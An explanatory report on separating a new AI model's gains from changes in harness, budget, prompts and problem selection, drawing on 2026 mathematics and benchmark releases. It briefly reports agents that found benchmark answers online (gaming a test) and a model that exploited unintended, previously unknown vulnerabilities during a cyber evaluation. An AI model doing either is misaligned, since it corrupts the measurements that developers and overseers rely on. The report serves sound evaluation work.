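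### One pipeline and three models

Huang and Yang (2025) changed the harness while keeping the model fixed in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points for a complete proof. In their harness, one model writes a solution, tries to improve it, lists the errors and gaps, and corrects them. The last two steps repeat until the solution passes five checks or the harness rejects it. The model had no web search, code or other tools.

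They compared their results with those of MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and pick the most promising one for human graders.

| Model | Best of 32 | Pipeline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 85.7% | 64.3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 85.7% | 47.6 |

With every model, the pipeline solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Five full solutions earn 35 of the 42 points, or 83.3%, so the reported 85.7% seems to include one point for partial work on the sixth.

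Unlike selection among finished drafts, a pipeline can repair a nearly correct proof. If 2% of a model's drafts are complete proofs, a set of 32 contains at least one only 48% of the time, and the model still has to recognise it. Huang and Yang also observed that Gemini almost always used all 32,768 of its reasoning tokens on the first draft, which is too few for a typical IMO problem. The pipeline's second step gave it more tokens. The gain from those extra tokens comes from effort, and any harness that let the model continue might have produced it.

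Huang and Yang write that GPT-5's rise from 38.1% (best of 32 answers) to 85.7% (with the pipeline) isolates the pipeline's contribution, but effort and grading also differed. They ran the pipeline an unstated number of times to get a correct solution. Each accepted solution takes at least seven calls to the model (a draft, an improvement and five checks). If every call used the same compute, the compute for 32 drafts would cover only four such runs. Human graders marked the best-of-32 answers, whereas Huang and Yang publish the pipeline's proofs as evidence.

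MathArena also ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% in the pipeline, which would have placed it 3rd among 434 human competitors, and 57.7% alone, which would have placed it 92nd. This is better evidence because outsiders ran the test and the contest took place after the code's release, but it still doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the extra effort.

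The results show how a harness can hide a difference between models, although the three models are from different companies, not successive generations. GPT-5 scored 16.7 points higher than Grok-4 with best-of-32 selection, but they tied in the pipeline, where both solved every problem except one very hard one. A developer who switched from Grok-4 with best-of-32 selection to GPT-5 with the pipeline would gain 64.3 points. The model accounts for 26% of that gain if the developer changes the model first, but none of it if they change the harness first.

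Another model did as well without the pipeline that same summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on the same contest, without the internet, code or other tools. Three former IMO winners graded its proofs. The model worked within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours, which limited its time but not its tokens. So a stronger model, with whatever effort it used, roughly matched weaker models that had the pipeline. The 2025 scores are now out of date, since by October 2026 an OpenAI model was solving open research problems, mostly from a single prompt.

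### Ten results in August, 372 in October

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions from an early version of its Astra model to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from a newer, unnamed model. The difference between the two releases does not necessarily show how much the model had improved.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the newer model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced results for about 9% of the problems. Dividing the 722 papers by 4,000 would give about 18%, because it counts some results more than once.

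*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. Large teams of agents and long exchanges with mathematicians therefore can't explain most of these results.

The effort per result was also modest. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This average excludes failed attempts. If each of those had also taken three hours, the 4,000 problems would have used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each group of results. The true figure could be higher, because an agent that finds a proof can stop, while one that doesn't may continue to its limit.

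A yield of 9% doesn't show how much better the new model is than Astra. If Astra would have solved 40 of the 4,000 problems, the new model solves nine times as many. If Astra would have solved 310, the new one solves only 20% more. The October figures fit both cases, and only running Astra on the same list could distinguish them.

The rise from ten results to 372 is even less informative. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it spent money on in August without solving them. Willison puts the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, while Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* estimates $2,000 for all ten. This tenfold uncertainty about the old model's effort would make it hard to match budgets even if the problem lists were the same.

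### Two generations on one list

OpenAI has published one comparison of the two models on the same problems. 第一财经's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a chart in which the newer model, at its best, solved nearly 48% of a selected set of open problems. This was almost three times GPT-6 Astra's best result, which must therefore have been about 16% or 17%.

The gap of about 31 points can't come from a longer list of problems, so the chart is much better evidence than the two releases. Its strength still depends on how OpenAI selected the set. The set favours the newer model if OpenAI chose problems on which that model's early runs had looked promising, and Astra's score would be too low if OpenAI chose problems that Astra had failed. The two models' best results may also have come at different budgets.

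The newer model's score depends heavily on the choice of problems. It solved nearly half of the selected set but only about 9% of the October list. Comparing Astra's 16% on the selected set with the newer model's 9% on the October list would make the newer model look worse.

Even the identity of the newer model is slightly uncertain. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says training began on 28 August. Within about five days, OpenAI was using the model on some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. If training continued during those weeks, the October release contains work by several versions of the weights, and anyone rerunning the problems later would have to specify which version they used.

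A score on a benchmark such as FrontierMath does include the failures. But comparing scores from different dates can mislead if the budget, tools or problems changed and nobody reran the old model. In the AISI-led experiment, a tenfold larger token budget alone added about 12 points on FrontierMath.

### Who chose the problem?

Before a system can solve an open problem, someone has to decide it is worth the computation. The workflow around the newer model's most famous result shows how much information can go into that choice.

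The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked in parallel and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. If all of them had run throughout, they would have worked for about 880,000 agent-hours. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of ChatGPT Pro, but this was clearly a much larger search than the average one in October.

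*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), a post about the announcement, quotes OpenAI's explanation of how the search began. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumours and a jump in their model's performance encouraged them to try it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They used Claude and Codex heavily and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company, and its team was using a similar approach. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI replied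 that the model did not look up user data, but he says it did not answer the question about training.

None of this makes the proof less valid, and because OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem, the rumours alone don't explain why this one was solved. But a team that hears a rumour that a problem has a solution can justify running thousands of agents on it instead of ten. A hint about the approach could help even more. A fair test of Astra on Navier–Stokes would therefore need the same number of agents and the same prompts, including anything in them that reflected what OpenAI had heard.

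### A three-day search and a paper finished by hand

Two results from November show how differently people can divide the work with a model. One is a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer queries to the input than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) describes its search for the proof in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026).

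The other is a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song give an algorithm in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) that uses no randomness and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods came extremely close, but closing the remaining gap had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson quotes their account of who did what in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

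The table lists these two alongside the Navier–Stokes proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

| | Navier–Stokes | Aaronson-Ambainis | Minimum spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's unnamed model | Anthropic model not open to the public | OpenAI's 6.2 Astra |
| Search | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | PSI's own research system, with a complete proof on the third day | A mixture of the "Ultra" and "Max" effort settings |
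| Checking | Lean, after 17 hours of translation by GPT-6 Astra | Lean, then human experts | The three authors |
| People | Chose the problems and launched the agents | Built the system and reviewed the paper | Verified, simplified and clarified the work |

Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal intellectual intervention from them. If they are right, people contributed little to the discovery but much to the finished paper. 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026) reports that at PSI, the AI also wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft and the formal proof. David Turturean, who developed the system, reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for its correctness. PSI's people did most of their work beforehand, when they built the harness.

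In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he doesn't know how much that harness contributed compared with the model. He was surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, since he assumed that OpenAI must have tried it. If OpenAI did try it, several things could explain why PSI succeeded. PSI's search lasted days, whereas the average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. PSI also used another company's model in a specialised harness, and it may have been lucky.

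The date could matter too. In August, four researchers then at Stanford proved the conjecture's prediction about quantum computers in a special case. PSI credits older ideas by other mathematicians, but any system that could read recent papers had more to work with in November than in July. Someone who reruns an older model on the conjecture should give it the same literature, apart from the proof itself.

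Three more runs would mostly settle how to attribute the result. PSI could give the Anthropic model the conjecture in a plain harness for three days, run an older Claude model in its research system for the same length of time, and repeat the original search. The repeat is necessary because one success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, using a 95% confidence interval. Likewise, an older model that failed once might still be just as good. Mathematicians have little reason to repeat a search once they have the theorem, so they normally skip the runs that attribution needs.

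A yes-or-no record of what a system solved also hides differences in quality. PSI's system improved its result twice after the first complete proof. The final version shows that some variable has an influence of at least about 1/*d*^6, where *d* is the degree of the polynomial that describes the quantum algorithm. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Both proofs concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers with *n* rows. Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit size needed to compute it grows at least like exp((log *n*)^(4/3)), up to a constant in the exponent. OpenAI's proof gives a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

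Aaronson thinks the two proofs use similar techniques. Since the companies used different models and presumably different harnesses, the similarity is weak evidence that neither company's software was essential. The evidence would be stronger if we knew the two searches were independent, but the Navier–Stokes episode shows that the companies hear about each other's work.

### What does the proof checker add?

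If the harness runs a proof checker such as Lean during the search and returns the errors to the model, the checker is part of the harness and can raise the chance of finding a proof. If people run it only after the search, it is part of the workflow and raises confidence in an existing proof.

Lean also makes repeated attempts far more useful. A model with a 2% chance of proving a theorem per attempt has an 87% chance of at least one proof in 100 attempts. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the one or two correct proofs among nearly a hundred wrong ones, many of which would look plausible. An older model with automatic checking might therefore beat a newer one whose output people must read.

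In the Navier–Stokes case, GPT-6 Astra, an older model, translated the proof into Lean, so it did part of the work behind a result that people credit to its successor. If a tester counts only Lean-certified proofs, a new model that is better at writing Lean will seem better at mathematics too, unless the tester uses the same translator for both generations.

Lean can verify a proof of a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what mathematicians intended. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Jim Halverson checked PSI's proof and Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version. The Stanford group and a colleague then wrote a shorter exposition for experts.

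Many of the October results had no comparable human reading when they appeared. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that only some of the 372 results had Lean certificates and that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, could not read one of the most important papers without AI help because its key claims were scattered through the text, so she asked Astra to put them together. The AI had already finished if the goal is a certified theorem, but human work makes up a larger share if the goal is a proof that other mathematicians can use, as in the minimum-spanning-tree paper.

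### Replacing the human with a prompt

Human help during the search is harder to measure than human editing afterwards. OpenAI had a chance to try measuring it with First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The company submitted attempts at all ten in February 2026, but without a proof checker, even the number of correct answers was uncertain. OpenAI (2026) judged that at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had originally thought its answer to problem 2 was also correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

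OpenAI staff guided the models by hand during the attempt, and the company later added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate those interactions. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the company now believes a simple prompting strategy can replace the original "chaotic sprint", in which human prompts broke the rules.

This is close to a useful ablation. If the February models solved the same five problems with fixed prompts, the staff's judgement during the runs was not essential. But The Stack describes the strategy together with an unreleased model, and a test that changed both could not separate the effect of better weights from the effect of less human help. The solutions are also no longer secret, so a rerun on the same ten problems would have to prevent the models from accessing the solutions.

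Huang and Yang's Olympiad experiment contains a cleaner example. They first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro short hints to try induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. They then removed the hints and changed nothing else. The pipeline still solved both problems but used more compute.

A hint and extra computation can substitute for each other. If a hint raises the chance of success per run from 2% to 10%, the average number of runs needed for a success falls from 50 to 10. A new model reported to need no hints might then just have had five times the computing budget. Huang and Yang don't publish how much extra computation was needed without hints, so nobody can calculate how much their hints saved.

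### A rerun with 400 open problems

OpenAI could measure the gain from Astra to its successor by drawing 400 of the October search's 4,000 problems at random and giving both models the same prompt, harness and budget. The successor should solve about 37. If Astra solved 12, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand, even if the two models solved completely different problems. At three hours per attempt, the 800 runs would take 2,400 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

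The sample has to come from the full list, because one drawn only from the 372 successes would favour the successor. Both models would have to work without internet access, because OpenAI has published the proofs. Astra's original weights date from before the October release, but a model trained later may have learned the solutions, so a clean three-generation comparison on these problems becomes less likely with each new model. One model should translate both sets of proofs into Lean, and mathematicians should compare the formal statements with the original problems before they see which model wrote which proof.

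A third set of runs could give Astra ten times the budget. If it then solved 35 problems instead of 12, most of the successor's lead would come from needing less computation. If it solved only 15, the newer weights would be solving problems that the old ones rarely solve even with a much longer search.

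## What should a claim of improvement disclose, and what do developers disclose now?

Most of the reruns proposed so far depend on details that only the developer knows, such as the turn limit, the prompts and the number of attempts. Three groups of researchers have suggested what developers and leaderboards should publish, but none asks for a rerun of the old model.

### Three proposals

Zhang and colleagues argue that comparisons of agents on long tasks are invalid unless the testers disclose the harness. They propose a "Harness Card" with seven parts:

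| Part | What the tester would publish |
|---|---|
| Execution | Type of machine, isolation, file and network access, time limits, maximum steps, how the evaluation starts |
| Tools | The tools, how the harness describes and selects them, the format of errors, which errors it retries |
| Context | Maximum length, ordering, rules for shortening and retrieving text, lasting memory, caching |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation, rollback |
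| Observability | What the harness logs, and whether anyone can audit failures afterwards |
| Verification | How the harness reads outputs, runs tests and checks the final answer |
| Governance | Permissions, forbidden actions, handling of secrets, points where a human must approve |

Testers must also either run every model in one specified harness or use a crossed design, which tests at least two models in each of at least two harnesses. They must keep the task order, machines, grading program, API settings and stopping rules the same. For a crossed design, Zhang and colleagues want testers to report, alongside the headline score, the variation across harnesses and across models, the ratio of the two, the number of model pairs whose order changes between harnesses, and the size of the interaction between model and harness relative to chance variation.

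The card covers time and steps but has no field for the model's reasoning setting, the tokens used, the cost or the number of attempts. A developer could fill it in completely without disclosing that the new model generated ten times as much reasoning at each step as its predecessor.

In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ask for much less. They say leaderboards should require each submission to state the model, the harness version, the dataset version and an environment hash (a short code that changes if any file in the test environment changes). Each submission should also include "at least one ablation across a non-model axis" against a fixed baseline. A developer could meet this rule by running the new model in the old harness, which would fill in one of the two missing cells in the crossed table, or by varying only the memory limit, from which readers would learn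 nothing about the harness.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on cost and logs. The researchers' software records every model call and calculates token use and dollar cost, and they published the logs of 21,730 runs. They call three changes essential: routine analysis of logs, shared testing software, and results that cover token use, types of failure and interactions with the harness.

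Their own logs are a good argument for the first of these, because they exposed two problems that a version number would not have. In eight cases, agents had found the benchmark's answers online. One customer-service harness contained test examples, which the researchers discovered only after paying for the runs.

A claim of improvement should also disclose the grading rule. On Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 77.8% on a test of reproducing scientific papers, or 95.5% after people corrected the automatic grading. The leaderboard has stopped adding new models, so readers can't use it to check the autumn 2026 releases.

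Some leaderboards already enforce similar rules. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* lists typical requirements for results produced with its testing software: at least five trials per task, matching task versions and no custom time or resource limits.

### Cost, secrecy, retired models and security

Extra runs cost money, but Gorinova and colleagues argue that choosing systems on misleading scores costs more, and that even one additional measurement helps. They give no figures. Zhang and colleagues spent $215.79 on their whole experiment, which covered nine combinations of model and harness and 1,800 attempts. Larger tests can cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. But a developer who has already tested the old and new systems needs to add only two combinations, the old model with the new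 harness and the new model with the old harness. If the full set of tasks is too expensive, the developer can run all four combinations on a random sample.

A company may also want to keep its harness secret, since companies compete partly on their harnesses. Publishing the scores of the mixed combinations and the harness's version number would reveal almost nothing about how the harness works. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer, because they couldn't repeat the test without the software.

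Old models are harder for outsiders to test because providers withdraw them or, as Kapoor and colleagues also found, silently replace them. The developer can avoid this problem by running the predecessor when it launches the new model, since it should still have the old weights then. Saved logs help if somebody later corrects the grading, but they can't show how the old model would have performed in a new harness.

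Publishing full logs may put test answers into the training data of future models, and cybersecurity logs may contain working attacks. Princeton encrypts its logs to keep out automatic scrapers, though anyone can download the program that decrypts them. For cyber tests, developers could let an independent tester read the logs and publish only the counts, limits and token totals. Those figures, such as 300 turns per model, would help an attacker very little.

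### What the release pages disclose

The table covers five claims from OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's November product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic gives the details of its methods in a separate system card.

| Claim | Old and new score | Predecessor rerun? | Do harness and version match? | Budget and reasoning setting | Runs and intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
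| OpenAI, coding: FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5%, 53.3% | Not stated | Same version; extra instruction listed only for the new model | Best score at any effort | Neither given |
| OpenAI, cyber: ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5%, 39.0% | Yes, since the test is new | Same version; harness not described | 300 turns | Neither given |
| OpenAI, mathematics: FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 83.0%, 97.6% | Not stated | Same version; harness not described | Best score at any effort | Neither given |
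| Anthropic, coding: FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4%, 49.1% | Not stated | Same version; harness not described | "Xhigh" for both | Neither given |
| Anthropic, cyber: CyScenarioBench | 61.7%, 76.3% | Not stated | Harness not described | Highest available for both | Neither given |

The old model is GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's rows, and Fable 5.1 (coding) or Mythos 5.1 (cyber) in Anthropic's. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

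OpenAI notes under its tables that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Part of a gain between two such scores may therefore come from extra effort, and lucky runs can inflate both scores. If a model had the same true score at five effort levels, and each measured score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five would be about 1.7 points too high on average. Most of this error cancels out in a comparison if both models have the same number of levels. Anthropic labels its coding result more clearly, although different models can still use different numbers of tokens at the same setting.

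OpenAI also changed the prompt for its coding test, instructing Astra to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. It prints the instruction in a footnote and says it did not optimise the prompt for this test. This openness is commendable, but the instruction might have helped Sol too. If Sol didn't have it, the 5.8-point gain combines the effects of the model and the prompt.

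The disclosure is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must figure out unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8%, but OpenAI ran Astra in a harness that "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The footnote doesn't name the settings or give Astra's score without the changes, so readers can't tell how much of the 92-point gap the changes explain.

OpenAI reports that Astra, together with an updated Codex harness, completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol did in the existing product. OpenAI makes clear that both the model and the harness changed, but it would have to time Sol in the updated harness to find how much of the speedup came from the model.

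Elsewhere on the same page, OpenAI reports effort next to the score. On a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Even this one pair of times is enough to rule out extra time as the explanation for the gain, though reporting the whole curve of score against effort, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, would be better still.

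The mathematics scores are consistent with a test of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40 and Sol about 34. If Astra solved every problem Sol did and six more, chance would produce a split this lopsided about 3% of the time. If Sol solved the one problem Astra missed, the split is seven to one, and that probability rises to 7%. OpenAI could show which case is correct by listing the problems each model solved.

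Anthropic's November table has no mathematics row. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 announced improved mathematical reasoning. However, OpenAI's table gives Fable 5.1 and its predecessor the same score on FrontierMath, 87.8%. The improvement may be real, since a small test can easily miss it, but readers need to know which results the announcement refers to.

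Mythos 5.2's 15-point lead over an OpenAI model in Anthropic's cyber row could come from easier tasks, since, according to a footnote, "each lab's scores are based on unique tasks". The comparison with Mythos 5.1 may still be sound if Anthropic gave both of its models the same tasks.

Google's headline claims are less specific. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents its model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity". *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promises frontier-level intelligence for complex coding at a lower cost. Neither headline includes a score, a budget or a named predecessor. "State of the art" compares a model with its competitors, so the label does not measure how much the model improved on its predecessor.

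### When the predecessor has two scores

The two companies' tables sometimes use different versions of the same benchmark. Fable 5.1 scores 50.9% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main in OpenAI's September table and 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0 in Anthropic's November table. Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a gain of almost 17 points, but a reader who compared that score with the September figure would conclude that the model had become slightly worse.

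The same model can also have different scores on the same version of a benchmark. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific computing, GPT-6 Astra has 64.6% in OpenAI's September table and 68.1% in Anthropic's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra and set a new record. Nine points above 64.6% would be 73.6%, which would not beat Fable 5.2's 74.6%, so OpenAI was probably counting from 68.1%. Measured from OpenAI's September figure, the gain would be about 12.5 points. Chance, a different effort setting or a change in the harness could explain the difference between the two GPT-6 Astra scores.

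Outside testers can help by measuring both the old and new models themselves. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by five points on a combined index of many tests. The older model now scores about 57, but OpenAI's September table gave it 61.2, presumably on an earlier version of the index. Comparing the new model's score of roughly 62 with the September figure would show a gain of less than one point.

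Prices can also help explain a drop in cost. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its prices by 20% for new input and output and by 60% for cached input. Even if every token had been cached, the price cuts alone would have left the cost at 40% of the old figure. The new model must have used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them, which is consistent with the claim in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model needs fewer output tokens.

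### One claim, rewritten

For the new version of ExploitBench, OpenAI collected 20 recent high-severity vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine, partly because models might have seen older ones in training. It reports that Astra achieved "substantially higher arbitrary code-execution rates than GPT‑5.6 Sol" (39.0% versus 5.5%) with far fewer output tokens.

In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit". Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The published scores leave a familiar gap:

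| | 300-turn limit | Looser limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.0% | Not published |

This assumes that Astra's 39.0% came from the standard 300-turn test. If so, the gain is 33.5 points at 300 turns. With looser limits, it is at least 27.5 points, provided that the extra turns don't lower Astra's score. The ratio of Astra's score to Sol's could fall to 3.4 if Astra rarely needs more than 300 turns, or stay at about seven if its score also doubles. The 5.5% shows what Sol can do in 300 turns, but somebody who wants to know what a patient attacker could do needs the right-hand column.

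The number of attempts also affects how precise the scores are. All three scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which fits ten attempts at each of the 20 vulnerabilities. The 95% margin around Astra's score would be about 7 points either way if those 200 attempts were independent, and about 21 points if all ten attempts at a given vulnerability had the same result. Even in that extreme case, Astra would have exploited about eight vulnerabilities and Sol one, a difference that chance would produce less than 4% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

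A well-specified claim would look like this, with letters for the details missing from the launch page:

> On 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choice in 39.0% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which we reran on the same vulnerabilities, did so in 5.5%. Both models used harness version A, the same prompt, reasoning setting B, a limit of 300 turns and C attempts per vulnerability. The difference is 33.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from D to E that groups attempts by vulnerability. When we raised the limit to F turns for both models, Astra succeeded in G% of attempts and Sol in 11.5%. Astra used an average of H tokens per attempt, and Sol used I. We counted an attempt as successful only if it exploited the assigned vulnerability.

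The last sentence matters because Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test, and the launch page doesn't explain how OpenAI scored those attempts. OpenAI should be able to fill in most of the letters from its existing logs. Only G might need new runs, with Astra working under the same looser limits as Sol.
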